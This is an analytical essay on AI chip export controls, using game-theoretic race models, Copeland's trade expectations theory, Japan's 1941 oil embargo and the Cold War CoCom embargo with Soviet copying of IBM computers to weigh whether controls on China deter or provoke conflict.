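The most obvious use of the time gained is safety work. In Gan's scenario, the chance of a catastrophe such as losing control of AI is 80% if both countries race at full speed. It falls to 29% if the leader alone pauses for a year and continues its safety research, and to 27% if both pause. The leader could get most of the benefit without an agreement, but it would use up its whole lead. These numbers are illustrative and are not estimates of real danger. They also depend on the assumption that the first country to finish ends the danger from both programmes. If the follower's programme remains dangerous until it finishes too, even a two-year joint pause leaves the risk at 79%.

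A leader could also prepare for when others have the same technology, since defensive work stays useful after the lead is gone. Sytsma recommends using the time to develop defences and to control the other things a person needs to cause harm with AI, since these may stay scarce after the models have spread. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner also prefers resilience to a strict attempt to keep AI out of dangerous hands, which she thinks would be ineffective and would damage freedom.

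A lead is harder to use for negotiation. A commentary in War on the Rocks argues that both sides might accept mutual monitoring of large training runs if neither expects a small lead to become a long monopoly. A leader that does expect a long monopoly has no incentive to take part, because monitoring would weaken its advantage. A leader may thus be least willing to negotiate when its controls seem to be working best. Even after an agreement, a pause shortens the time a violator would need to catch up, because compute keeps growing. In Gan's example, a follower that broke the agreement at the start would need 12 months to catch up, but after two years of compliance it would need less than six.

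The leader may simply race on. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study, model two equal countries that each choose between a normal pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. The first to reach AGI gets A and the other gets B. If either accelerates, both bear a cost c for the added danger. A country that keeps the normal pace while the other accelerates comes first with probability x, which is less than one half. Each country accelerates, whatever the other does, if

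(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

Suppose that coming first is worth 100, coming second is worth 40, and the slower country has a 30% chance of winning. A country that accelerates alone then raises its expected result by 12, from 70 to 82, before accounting for the danger. If the danger subtracts 8, both accelerate and end up with 62 each, instead of the 70 they would have had at the normal pace. If it subtracts 20, both can safely keep to the normal pace as long as each trusts the other to do the same.

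Adding a lead to this example shows when extra time might make a government more careful. Suppose chip controls give the leader an 80% chance of coming first if both sides keep the normal pace, and 90% if it alone accelerates. Accelerating now gains the leader only 6, less than the 8 it loses by doing so, so it does better to keep the normal pace. But once the follower accelerates, the leader bears the shared loss whatever it does, so it does better to accelerate if that improves its odds at all. A lead therefore encourages restraint only while the rival keeps the normal pace, and a rival under an embargo has good reason to accelerate.

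Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again each round until one of them reaches AGI. Cooperation is then easier if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, because the ordinary returns from AI count for more in the meantime. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also for RAND, is more pessimistic. He starts from a game in which cooperation would bring the highest growth but the United States and China sabotage each other instead. Repeating the game makes the competition worse, as does adding "wonder weapons" or the option of a first strike. Conditions for cooperation appear only when he includes accumulating dangers that threaten both sides, such as misuse or loss of control. Root's result counts against the claim that denial can replace force, because his players go beyond denial.

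### How controls wear out

In the RAND model behind Sytsma's warning that controls can weaken on their own, each actor weighs the value of an AI capability against the cost of acquiring it. That cost falls as hardware, algorithms and general knowledge improve, so more actors seek a capability that the controlling governments want few to have. Stopping them takes more effort, and may eventually take more than those governments can sustain. Failure is not inevitable, because it requires three conditions to hold at once and policy can influence two of them. A government can also prolong the delay by using forms of enforcement that don't become much more expensive as the number of actors rises.

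By the earlier formula, if methods improve threefold a year and chips improve at Epoch's rate of 1.49 times a year, the cost of reproducing a given model falls by a factor of about 4.5 each year. A control that doubled the cost would then delay a rival by less than six months. Sytsma adds that such measures mainly affect actors who are nearly undecided whether the capability is worth its price. A great power that considers AGI vital to its survival is probably not one of them.

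China can respond to export controls by building substitutes. The International Center for Law & Economics (2025) warns that if transformative AI is a decade or more away, China may become self-sufficient in chips before it arrives, in which case the controls would have sped up China's independence while harming American companies. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* reports a similar argument, that overly strict controls encourage competing technologies which may end up better than America's, though it faults both sides of the debate. Chinese chipmakers still face serious obstacles to mass production, as Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* explains, so it is uncertain how quickly China can build substitutes.

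For illustration, suppose that substitutes halve the tenfold gap in compute every two years. At fifteenfold growth in effective compute, the delay would shrink from ten months to seven after two years and to four after four years. If the decisive period came within the first two years, the leader would still be at least seven months ahead, more than twice as long as the final, fastest half of Gan's scenario. A temporary control can therefore serve its purpose, but if the decisive period came in ten years, the control would have stopped working long before.

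CSIS expects almost the opposite timing. It thinks China can match today's largest training runs by pooling smuggled, modified and domestic chips, but that this will stop working once a single frontier model needs millions of them, perhaps by 2030. Controls would then hurt China more over time, provided that demand for compute grew faster than China's own chip production. CSIS also warns that Chinese developers might find methods or types of chip that make the controls less relevant.

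Governments have to decide on controls without knowing when the decisive period will come, or whether there will be one. The target country's leaders have to guess too. If they expect to make their own chips in five years and AGI to arrive in ten, they can wait. If they expect AGI in two years, their own chips will come too late to help, and waiting will look much more dangerous.

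## Trade expectations theory and Japan's decision for war in 1941

Dale Copeland, a political scientist at the University of Virginia, introduced trade expectations theory in a 1996 article and developed it in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015). He argues that how much a state trades today matters less in decisions about war than whether its leaders expect to be able to keep trading. Dependence on a rival gives them a reason to keep the peace if they expect trade to continue, but a reason to fight if they expect the rival to cut them off.

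Copeland was trying to settle an old disagreement about whether trade prevents war. Liberals think it does, because a war would interrupt the trade. Realists think a state that depends on others is vulnerable, and may try to escape by seizing the resources and markets it needs. In *Trade Expectations and Great Power Conflict* (2015), a review of Copeland's book, Jack Snyder finds considerable evidence for both views. In *On Economic Interdependence and War* (2017), Morelli and Sonno attribute part of the disagreement to how researchers measured trade. Those who measured trade between two countries relative to the size of their economies found that more trade was associated with fewer armed disputes. Another researcher, who measured it as a share of each country's total trade, found no such benefit.

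Copeland agrees with realists that leaders seek security above all, but he doesn't assume that leaders always expect the worst. Gartzke (2017), in *Theoretical and Methodological Reflections on Economic Interdependence and War*, doubts that Copeland's emphasis on the future is new, since losing trade could only ever deter leaders who anticipated the loss. He adds that if expectations determine whether states go to war, the theory is really about beliefs, and Copeland explains too little about where leaders get them.

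### The expected value of trade

Copeland gives a numerical example in his reply to three political scientists' reviews of the book, in McAllister, Fordham and colleagues (2016), *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11*. A country that traded with nobody would produce 100. Trade with a rival raises this to 110, because the country can specialise. If the rival later stops trading, output falls to 85, below the original 100, because the country's economy now relies on goods it can't get. Copeland measures the country's dependence as the whole drop from 110 to 85, or 25. If trade raises the rival's output from 100 to only 107, and losing that trade would reduce it to 95, the rival's dependence is 12. He looks mainly to the more dependent country to explain whether war breaks out.

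The expected value of trade lies somewhere between the gain and the loss, depending on how likely the country thinks a cut-off is. Hu Ran (2021), in *贸易预期与大国冲突前景*, a review from Peking University, describes the calculation in words. As a formula, it is

E = (1 − p)G − pC,

where p is the chance of a cut-off, G is the gain from trade and C is the loss after a cut-off, both compared with self-sufficiency. In the example, G is 10 and C is 15, so E = 10 − 25p.

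| Chance of a cut-off | Expected value of trade |
|---|---|
| 10% | 7.5 |
| 30% | 2.5 |
| 40% | 0 |
| 60% | −5 |
| 90% | −12.5 |

The sign changes at 40%. Current trade is the same in every row, so an observer who looked only at trade figures could not tell a country with good prospects from one that expected disaster.

A negative value isn't enough to cause a war, because the country's leaders still have to compare it with the value of fighting. If they think a war would leave the country 8 worse off than self-sufficiency, after counting whatever it might conquer, they would fight only if they put the chance of a cut-off above 72%. If they think a war would leave it 30 worse off, they would not fight even if a cut-off were certain.

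Patrick Shea, one of the reviewers, objects that the loss is temporary, because a country that loses its trade can rebuild the industries it gave up and return to 100. Copeland answers that its rivals will keep growing in the meantime. If they reach 115, 120 and 130, the country will still have fallen behind them despite recovering its output. Shea also points out that Copeland assumes leaders care as much about the distant future as about the present, which leaves open whether they would fight over a loss they expected in one year or in a hundred.

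Copeland lists six developments that could lead a supplier to restrict trade. They include fear of the customer's economic growth, which is close to the American motive for the chip controls, and suspicion of the customer's designs on a third country, which was important in 1941. He also warns of a spiral in which one country's efforts to secure its supplies look aggressive to another, which then restricts trade further. He thinks leaders usually act moderately because they see this danger, but sometimes conclude they can no longer avoid it.

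### Two centuries of crises and wars

Copeland tested the theory on relations between great powers from 1790 to 1991, which he divided into 40 case periods. He started a new period when the powers' behaviour changed sharply, or when a dispute concerned a different region or had largely separate causes. He counted the Napoleonic Wars as one period and divided the Cold War into 11. He relied on diplomatic documents and the work of historians, because nobody had surveyed past leaders about their expectations, and judged which theory or theories explained each period.

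He found that trade or investment played an important part in 30 of the 40 periods. One of the rival theories he tested, economic realism, predicts that dependent states will grab resources when they can, whatever their prospects for trade.

| Theory | Periods it helps to explain | Share of the 30 periods | Share of all 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade expectations | 26 | 87% | 65% |
| Economic realism | 11 | 37% | 28% |
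| Liberalism | 3 | 10% | 8% |

These figures can't refute the liberal view, though Copeland calls them potentially devastating for it. Liberals claim that trade prevents wars, and a list of wars leaves out those that trade prevented. Morelli and Sonno make this objection, as does Gartzke. Benjamin Fordham cites the peace between Britain and the United States after their crisis of 1895–96 as one example that the list omits. Copeland did include some periods in which tensions fell, such as the end of the Cold War, but these involve countries that were already rivals. Gartzke suggests that trade may prevent war earlier, by stopping countries from becoming rivals.

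Critics also question how Copeland coded his cases. Fordham objects that Copeland never defines a great power, so China counts as one in the Opium War but not in the Korean War. He adds that Copeland covers some periods in only a few sentences. Copeland replies that these are mostly periods he conceded to other explanations, which makes it unlikely that he was exaggerating his theory's success.

A more serious problem, which Hu identifies, is that Copeland has no rule for how pessimistic leaders must be before their pessimism counts as a cause of war. Copeland thinks Germany went to war in 1914 partly because it feared future exclusion from trade, although its current trade was high. Hu answers that Britain was Germany's largest trading partner and was not restricting trade with it. Without a rule, a historian who already knows that a war broke out can nearly always find an official who was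 worried about supplies. The 87% figure therefore reflects one well-read scholar's judgments. It is good evidence that fears about trade often accompany great-power conflict, but it isn't the probability that an embargo will lead to war.

### How Japan lost its oil

Copeland treats Japan in 1941 in more detail than any other case. Monteiro and Debs (2018) point out in *An Economic Theory of War* that the case is a puzzle for the usual bargaining models, in which a rising state waits, because Japan had been rising for decades yet attacked a much larger economy. Copeland argues that the loss of trade led Japan's leaders to see their country as a declining state.

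By the late 1930s Japan was fighting a long war in China and bought roughly four fifths of its oil from the United States. The US government restricted exports to Japan in stages. In July 1939 it gave notice that it would end the two countries' commercial treaty, which left it free to restrict exports from January 1940. In July 1940 President Roosevelt began to require licences to export aviation fuel and the best grades of scrap metal. In September, as Japanese troops entered northern Indochina, he banned exports of iron and steel scrap to Japan. He still allowed exports of ordinary oil because he feared that Japan would otherwise seize the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia.

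In July 1941 Japan moved into southern Indochina as well, and on 26 July Roosevelt froze Japanese assets in the United States. The order required Japan to get a licence to spend its dollars but did not ban oil exports, and Roosevelt told his officials he was willing to let some oil through. But the officials who handled the applications, the most influential of whom was Dean Acheson of the State Department, released no money, so Japan got no American oil. Britain and the Dutch East Indies imposed restrictions of their own.

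Historians disagree about whether Acheson went further than Roosevelt wanted or did what Roosevelt privately hoped he would. Copeland thinks Roosevelt knowingly kept the sanctions in place. Germany had invaded the Soviet Union in June, and if Japan had used American oil to attack from the east, the Soviet Union might have collapsed. In his view, Roosevelt accepted that the sanctions would lead Japan to move south instead. Whatever the American government intended, the Japanese government had to judge its prospects by whether the oil arrived, and by September it had good reason to think none would.

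Japan had a small stockpile of oil. On 31 July the navy's chief of staff, Nagano Osami, told the emperor that it would last about two years, or a year and a half if Japan went to war. At those rates, six months of waiting would use up a quarter of the stock and leave enough for little more than 13 months of fighting. Delay therefore made a later war harder to win, and Japan's leaders could calculate roughly by how much.

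On 6 September the leaders met before the emperor and agreed to be ready for war by late October while continuing to negotiate. The prime minister, Konoe Fumimaro, wanted an agreement with the United States, but his army minister, Tojo Hideki, refused to withdraw Japan's troops from China. Konoe resigned in October and Tojo succeeded him. On 5 November the leaders decided to attack in early December if diplomacy had not succeeded by then. Japan then offered to leave southern Indochina in return for oil and an end to American obstruction of its war in China. On 26 November the American secretary of state, Cordell Hull, replied with terms calling for Japan to withdraw from both China and Indochina. The leaders approved war on 1 December, and Japan attacked Pearl Harbor six days later.

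Copeland stresses that Japan's leaders were reluctant to go to war. They tried three rounds of diplomacy in 1941, and he finds that supporters of a deal prevailed in each round until late November. The leaders knew they would probably lose a war, but they thought a peace without oil would be worse.

### Oil or the war in China

The main rival explanation is that Japan went to war because its army would not give up China. The United States imposed its restrictions in response to Japanese expansion, and Japan could probably have regained access to oil by withdrawing. The chance of a cut-off therefore depended partly on Japan's own choices. The oil shortage alone can't explain why Japan's leaders preferred fighting the United States to leaving China.

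Copeland traces Japan's determination to control Manchuria, in north-eastern China, back to 1890. He argues that Japan's leaders saw the region as the key to the country's economic future, so giving it up would also have meant decline. Richard Maass replies that fear of decline is hard to tell apart from ambition. Japan wanted to dominate its region much as the United States dominated the Western Hemisphere, and a state that regards anything less than dominance as decline will always seem to be acting defensively.

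Other critics emphasize politics inside the Japanese government. Fordham points out that assassinations and other political violence had helped determine who was left to make the decision. Those who remained cared so much about Japan's standing as a great power that they were willing to start a war they expected to lose, and a different group might have chosen otherwise. Hu suspects that militarist ideology explains more than trade does. Copeland answers that records of the leaders' meetings show real disagreement, and that army extremists never took over the state. But these records can't be used to refute Fordham's point, because people who had already been excluded from power did not attend the meetings.

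Shea also points out that Copeland himself thinks Japan would have used the oil to attack the Soviet Union if Washington had agreed to restore it. Copeland accepts that Japan was determined to attack in one direction or the other, and says he aims to explain why the war was with the United States. This weakens 1941 as a warning about embargoes in general. In Copeland's own account, the embargo changed whom Japan attacked but did not turn a peaceful country into an aggressor. It even achieved part of its purpose, because Japan became more cautious towards the Soviet Union and returned to negotiations. For the United States, however, the change meant an attack on its own fleet instead of a war it might not have had to fight in.

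The two explanations are more compatible than their supporters suggest. There was no deal because Japan would not end its war in China. The oil shortage explains why Japan sent its forces south and why it attacked when it did, before its fuel reserve shrank further.

### Chips compared with oil

Hu reports that in 2015, years before the chip controls, Copeland wrote that China's growing economic dependence was, perhaps apart from Taiwan, a major factor that could damage relations with the United States, but also the factor most likely to keep the peace. Hu thinks the two countries have been caught since 2017 in the kind of spiral Copeland described, as each treats more and more of their trade as a matter of security.

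Advanced chips are much less vital to China today than oil was to Japan. Japan's ships and aircraft would have stopped without oil. China still has working armed forces and a large economy without the best chips, and its AI developers trail the Americans by months. The two losses would seem similar only to someone who believed that a lead of a few months in AI could decide the balance of power.

Chips also aren't used up the way oil is. Japan's leaders could estimate when their tanks would be empty, but a chip that China owns today will still work next year. It will, however, be worth less relative to the rival's growing stock. If a country began with a tenth of its rival's compute and added nothing while the rival's grew fivefold a year, it would have a fiftieth after one year. Copeland thinks leaders fear this kind of steep relative decline most. But China makes its own chips and its stock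 keeps growing, so it faces no date after which it will be unable to act.

Oil and chips differ most in what force could achieve. Japan captured the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies in early 1942, repaired the damaged wells, and shipped oil home until American submarines had sunk too many of the tankers. Taiwan's chip plants would be far harder to use after an invasion, because they rely on skilled staff and a steady supply of foreign machines, parts and materials, all of which a war would interrupt. China could much more easily stop the plants from producing for anyone. This would hurt American AI developers, who rely heavily on Taiwan's chips, so China could narrow the gap even if it gained no chips itself. Japan would not have benefited in this way from destroying the Dutch oil fields, because the United States had plenty of oil at home.

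China's position could be worse than Japan's in one respect. Washington told Japan, at least in outline, what it would have to do to get its oil back. The chip controls aim mainly to slow China down, and no similar concession would obviously end them. Copeland expects leaders to be more willing to fight when they think they can't change whatever is making them pessimistic. So a government that sees no way to negotiate an end to an embargo may be more dangerous than one that has rejected the terms it was offered.

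Nuclear weapons are the strongest reason to doubt the analogy. Japan's leaders in 1941 could hope that the Americans would tire of the war and accept a settlement, but China's leaders would have to consider that a war might destroy their cities. In the earlier example, a country that expected to be 30 worse off after a war would not fight even if it were certain to lose its trade. Rendall and colleagues also find it hard to imagine either superpower going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless.

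They add, however, that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and that a government might do so again to keep a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. The formula shows how a belief about AI could lead a government to take that risk. Suppose Chinese leaders became convinced that whoever led in AI would soon be able to disarm everyone else, and so put the loss from a cut-off at 50 instead of 15. They would then prefer a war that left them 30 worse off if they thought the chance of a cut-off was above 67%.

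### Whether the controls make Taiwan less safe

Since so many advanced chips come from Taiwan, the controls may affect how Beijing weighs an attack on the island. Critics argue that the controls give China less to lose from a war, because they already keep Chinese companies from buying the best chips made in Taiwan.

This is the liberal argument that trade makes conflict less likely, and some statistical evidence supports it. Morelli and Sonno measure how much two countries depend on each other by dividing the trade between them by their combined total imports. In their data, pairs with a higher ratio are less likely to have a militarised dispute, and the effect is stronger between countries that are close together. However, most such disputes are much smaller than an invasion, and an embargo on one type of chip would change the ratio only slightly. If two countries' combined imports were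 1,000, of which 100 came from each other, an embargo that removed 20 would lower the ratio from 0.10 to about 0.08.

How much the embargo matters depends on how much an attack would harm China in other ways. Suppose an invasion would do China 60 units of harm, plus another 8 if it also cut off a supply of advanced chips. Under the embargo, China has already lost those chips, so the total falls from 68 to 60, or by about 12%, which would rarely change the decision. But if Chinese leaders thought a blockade of the island would do only 10 units of harm, the embargo would lower the total from 18 to 10, or by almost half. The critics' argument is therefore weak for a full invasion and stronger for a limited operation that Beijing thought it could control.

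Even then, trade may not matter much. Gartzke argues that wars are so expensive that lost trade seldom adds much to their total cost. He finds that since the Second World War, fewer than 4% of pairs of countries have traded enough for the loss to change the cost of a serious conflict substantially. The controls also leave most of China's trade with Taiwan unrestricted, including its purchases of less advanced chips, so Beijing would still have a good deal to lose.

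Paul Triolo, in The Cairo Review, makes a second argument, which concerns the harm an attack would do to the Americans. He thinks that if Beijing believed American companies were close to AGI on chips made in Taiwan, it might take action against the island that it would not otherwise have considered. He attributes this added danger directly to the chip controls and to the belief that the first country to reach AGI will gain a decisive advantage. But he combines two causes that would need different remedies. The motive he describes comes from America's access to Taiwanese chips, and it would remain if China had access too. If the controls ended, the only difference would be that China also hurt itself when it stopped production. If Triolo is right about the motive, persuading Beijing that AGI will not be decisive, or making fewer of America's chips in Taiwan, would do more good than ending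 the controls.

Maass observes that in most of Copeland's cases the powers came into conflict over a third place each considered vital to its economy, not because one of them stopped selling to the other. Taiwan fits that description, as the Dutch East Indies did in 1941. But Beijing claimed Taiwan long before the island made advanced chips, just as Japan was fighting in China before it lost its oil. If China did attack Taiwan, it would be hard to separate the effect of the embargo from that of the older aim, as it is for Japan in 1941.

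Selling China more chips would not necessarily make Taiwan safer. China would have more to lose from a war, but also from a later embargo, because Chinese companies would come to rely on the supply and have less reason to build their own chips. In Copeland's formula, larger sales raise both the gains from trade (G) and the losses from being cut off (C). The sales make peace more attractive only if Chinese leaders expect them to last, which they might not after several years of Washington repeatedly changing and tightening its rules.

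## The Cold War embargo and Soviet copying of Western computers

For more than forty years the United States and its allies refused to sell the Soviet bloc much of their best technology, yet the two superpowers never went to war. Unlike the oil embargo on Japan, the Soviet case seems to support the claim that a state can hold a rival back without fighting it. It also shows what a great power does when it can't buy the computers it wants.

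### How CoCom worked

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, coordinated the Western embargo. It began work in January 1950 with the United States, Britain, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg. Norway, Denmark, Canada and West Germany joined within months, and Portugal, Japan, Greece and Turkey by 1953. Spain and Australia joined in the 1980s, bringing the membership to 17. Members met in Paris, largely in secret, under a gentlemen's agreement rather than a treaty, so no decision was legally binding.

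The Office of Technology Assessment (1979), in *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a study for the US Congress, attributes the early cooperation to American economic power. In 1949 Western Europe received almost $6.3 billion in American aid, while its trade with Eastern Europe was worth about $1.8 billion. By 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid.

CoCom kept separate lists for munitions, atomic energy and industrial goods. Members argued mostly about the industrial list, which covered goods with both civilian and military uses, such as computers and jet engines. They agreed not to sell the most sensitive of these goods, but they could sell others in limited quantities or on condition that they monitored how the buyer used them.

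A government that wanted to sell an embargoed item had to ask for an exception, and every other CoCom member had to agree. CoCom approved nearly all requests, rejecting 12 of 1,380 in 1974 and 31 of 1,087 in 1977. The United States objected to 30 of those 31. Yet the United States, which had the strictest national controls, made almost half of the requests, probably because its companies led the world in computers. Computers accounted for 63% of the value of the exceptions that CoCom approved in 1977.

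The embargo tightened and loosened with the state of relations between East and West. According to one estimate reproduced by the Office of Technology Assessment, the industrial list grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War. It shrank to 118 by July 1958 and later settled at about 150. Communist China faced stricter controls than the Soviet Union until 1957. During the détente of the 1970s, CoCom members sold more under exceptions to the embargo, and the value of these sales rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977. According to a CIA paper, the embargo loosened because the Soviet Union could make more of the listed goods itself, many members wanted the trade, and countries outside CoCom had begun to sell the same goods.

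After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States persuaded its partners to stop allowing exceptions for exports to the Soviet Union, according to the National Academies. The controls loosened again at the end of the Cold War, when the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, complained that West Germany in particular was challenging American leadership of CoCom. The members disbanded CoCom in 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, lets each country decide for itself what to sell.

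### Why the Soviet bloc copied IBM

In 1964 IBM announced the System/360, a family of computers of different sizes that could all run the same programs. The Soviet Union had 26 institutes and design bureaus working on computers, and most of their machines could not share programs or equipment. The government's plan for 1966 called for a compatible Soviet family named Ryad, meaning "row", which later became the Unified System, or ES. V. V. Przhijalkovskiy, one of the chief designers of the ES, describes this history in the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *Historic Review on the ES Computers Family*.

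On 27 January 1967 a commission under the mathematician A. A. Dorodnitsyn recommended that Ryad adopt the System/360 architecture, the instructions and data formats that IBM's programs relied on. The leadership may have favoured IBM earlier. Holland (1974) recalls in *Soviet Cybernetics Review*, a RAND journal, that a senior official of the Soviet Academy of Sciences had leaked such a decision to the journal about ten years before.

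The commission mainly wanted IBM's software. In 1969 Dorodnitsyn told a government committee that the Soviet stock of programs was about where the American one had been in 1960. A Soviet machine with IBM's architecture could run programs that already existed.

In the summer of 1969 Bashir Rameev, who was in charge of Ryad's software, proposed switching from IBM to closely related designs from the British company ICL and the German company Siemens, which were ready to help. V. K. Levin, the deputy chief designer, writes in the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part I)* that the government looked into buying licences from them but did not provide the foreign currency in time. Political conflicts with the West also made a deal uncertain. In December 1969 senior officials decided to stay with IBM, and Rameev left the project. If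 Levin is right, the embargo was only part of the reason the Soviet bloc copied without a licence.

*How IBM Won* (Bodrova and Kalinov, 2025) uses declassified archives to explain the decision. By 1967 Soviet leaders had accepted that their earlier efforts had failed and the gap was still growing. Bodrova and Kalinov blame the ministries' narrow interests and a failure to foresee how important computers would become. They add that the authorities ignored other options that leading scientists proposed.

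### How they did it

Much of the work began with reading IBM's manuals, which the company had to publish for customers all over the world. Levin recalls that many Soviet bookshops sold translations of them. In 1970 the project sent programmers to East Germany to use an IBM computer, and in 1971 its main institute in Moscow started up a second-hand System/360, as Levin recounts in Part II of the essay. The Soviets probably stole equipment too. Time magazine reported that KGB agents had "evidently" taken a System/360 from West Germany in the late 1960s. But the CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980) concludes that IBM's technical information, both published and proprietary, helped the designers more than the machines did.

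Levin denies direct copying, because his engineers adopted only the architecture and designed their own circuits. *The Soviet Bloc's United System of Computers* (1978), a survey of the project, describes the result as "effectively a reverse engineering" of the IBM machines. The two descriptions are compatible, since a designer can reproduce what a computer does without copying its circuits. The copies varied in quality. Hungarian engineers failed to run an IBM program on the smallest Soviet model, while the East German model ran IBM's operating system unchanged.

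Copying still took substantial resources. Six countries took part, and a Soviet official said the project employed 20,000 scientists and engineers and another 300,000 technicians and workers at 70 plants.

### How far behind they came

The first Ryad computer passed its tests in 1971 and went into production in 1972, eight years after IBM's announcement. *Soviet RYAD Computer Program*, an early intelligence assessment, found the programme at least three years behind schedule and "in serious trouble". The CIA's 1980 study estimated that the bloc was about seven years behind the West in general-purpose computers in the mid-1970s. It forecast that the lag would grow, and that in the late 1980s the bloc would be using machines comparable to Western models of the early 1970s.

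The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) gives the lag for separate technologies, based on information up to November 1984.

| Technology | Soviet lag |
|---|---|
| Semiconductor memory | 3 to 5 years |
| Microprocessors | 4 to 6 years |
| Magnetic disks | about 10 years |
| Supercomputers | at least 9 years |

These figures compare when each side first delivered an equivalent product. The CIA thought the lag would be at least several years longer if it could also account for quality and volume. Companies outside the Communist world shipped over 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the CIA suspected that Soviet production was 100 to 1,000 times smaller.

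Soviet copies of American microprocessors mostly appeared four to seven years after the originals. The K1804 came out in 1981, six years after the AMD chip it was modelled on. The K1800 followed a Motorola chip by seven years, and the K1810, released in 1983, followed Intel's 8086 by six. Soviet designers also modelled a minicomputer, the SM-4, on the PDP-11, which the American company DEC had introduced in 1970. Meanwhile, the Soviet bloc kept trying to get the originals. Time's *Playing Computer Catch-Up* describes how bogus companies in Western Europe bought computers and smuggled them to Moscow, and how the United States seized several DEC machines on the way.

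A country that only copies can't catch up, because it has to wait for the original and then needs years to reproduce it. The historian Chris Miller argues that by the time Soviet engineers had fully copied a Western plant, the technology had moved on. Ryad's designers also had to follow each change IBM made to its architecture to keep using its software.

The choice pushed aside much original Soviet design. By 1980 Ryad accounted for essentially all of the bloc's work on general-purpose computers. The Minsk factory never built the third-generation family it had planned. Designers in Yerevan had produced the Nairi-3, which Levin considers the first Soviet machine of that generation, but after 1975 they replaced it with one that resembled the PDP-11. Soviet engineers still produced original designs for more specialised machines, such as the PS-2000, which Levin admits was an impressive success.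 He still thinks that copying IBM raised the general level of Soviet computing. He may be right, since the older Soviet designs had little software, but he was one of the project's leaders and is not a neutral judge.

### Farewell and Toshiba

Soviet spies had already helped to copy the atomic bomb, and in 1963 the KGB set up a department, Directorate T, to acquire Western technology. By the early 1980s about 1,000 KGB agents worldwide were working to steal it, including some 60 at the consulate near Silicon Valley and 100 at the embassy in Tokyo. These figures come from *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025), a Texas National Security Review article on what CoCom can teach the United States about China.

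An engineer who had worked in Directorate T gave the West a collection of documents code-named Farewell. The US Defense Department used them to calculate that Soviet acquisitions had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s. If so, the Soviet Union had made about 16 years' worth of American progress in ten years.

The later figure fits the CIA's estimate for microprocessors, but the earlier one looks doubtful. The CIA had put the lag in general-purpose computers at seven years in the mid-1970s. If the lag in microelectronics had been the same, the Soviets would have narrowed it by about two years instead of six. The Defense Department also wanted stricter controls, and a large estimate of the losses helped its case.

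Some of the most useful Soviet purchases were legal. The Nixon administration let an American company sell the Soviet Union machines for making precision ball bearings, which probably improved the guidance of Soviet missiles.

The best-known illegal sale involved Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned company. They sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines, which a Leningrad shipyard used to make quieter submarine propellers. American analysts discovered the propellers in 1987. The propellers made Soviet submarines much harder for NATO to track, and companies from two of the United States' closest partners had made this possible. Toshiba had at first refused to sell, but changed its mind when it learned that French companies were selling similar machines. An embargo that depends on several countries can fail in this way, because a company that obeys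 the rules loses the sale and the rival country gets the machine anyway.

### The embargo or the Soviet economy

The economist Philip Hanson, in a standard study of Soviet technology imports, concluded that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military power. Maurice Mountain, who had run the Defense Department's export controls, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. Even two years would be a good result for a policy that killed nobody.

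But much of the lag had causes inside the Soviet Union. The CIA's 1985 study lists nine reasons for it, and the embargo is not among them. Factory managers had to meet production quotas and gained little by taking risks on new products. Secrecy kept engineers from learning what others had already done, and officials worried that people might use computers against the state.

The Soviet Union bought a complete factory from a Japanese company to make plated-wire memory, a type of computer memory that could withstand radiation. The company handed over the factory in December 1976, the same year it stopped making such memory itself. The factory could produce 120 million bits a year, but it made fewer than eight million in its first 18 months, under 5% of its capacity. The equipment worked, but output was low because the Soviet metals were of poor quality.

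Both explanations can be right. An older CIA paper says that the controls had kept modern production equipment out of Soviet hands, and also that the Soviet economy was slow to turn science into products. The 1985 study adds that obtaining another complete factory could close a particular gap, at least for a time. So the embargo probably lengthened the lag, but the poor performance of the Soviet economy caused much of it, and American policy cannot count on a rival having the same weakness.

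The lag also did less military harm than its length suggests. The CIA believed that the Soviet Union had enough computers for its most important military projects, and that ordinary users and allies bore most of the shortage. Lind and Mastanduno point out that the Soviet Union remained a dangerous military rival for four decades. As an alternative to preventive attack, the embargo at best slowed the Soviet Union down, and the West relied on other means, above all nuclear deterrence, to protect itself against the military power the Soviet Union still had.

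### Three lessons for controls on China

Lind and Mastanduno first argue that controls tend to expand, even when they start narrow. Almost any advanced technology has some military use, governments are tempted to punish bad behaviour with new restrictions, and politicians attack each other for being soft. When Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in trucks from a factory with Western equipment, goods that had seemed harmless began to look strategic. In the 1980s the Defense Department insisted on restricting personal computers that anyone could buy in a shop.

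CoCom's list supports this lesson only in part. It more than tripled between 1949 and 1952, but then lost over half its items and never returned to its former length. A count of items is a crude measure, since a single entry for computers covers more each year, but the decline suggests that allies with a veto can shrink a list. The United States today negotiates with each country separately, so its partners have no veto.

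The article's next lesson is that a determined buyer will get much of what it wants, and that more gets past the controls as time passes. Its last lesson is that allies may resent the controls more than the target does. After Poland declared martial law in 1981, the United States tried to stop European companies from supplying products that used American technology for a Soviet gas pipeline. Margaret Thatcher, usually a close ally, spoke of being "deeply wounded by a friend". European governments told their companies to ignore the order, and the sanctions hardly affected the Soviet Union.

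Kevin Wolf and Emily Weinstein draw a different conclusion from the Cold War. They want the advanced democracies to set up a new organisation, "CoCom's daughter", with common rules for exports to China, Russia and other authoritarian states. Lind and Mastanduno agree that this could improve enforcement, but fear it would force countries to choose openly between Washington and Beijing, and that some would refuse to join.

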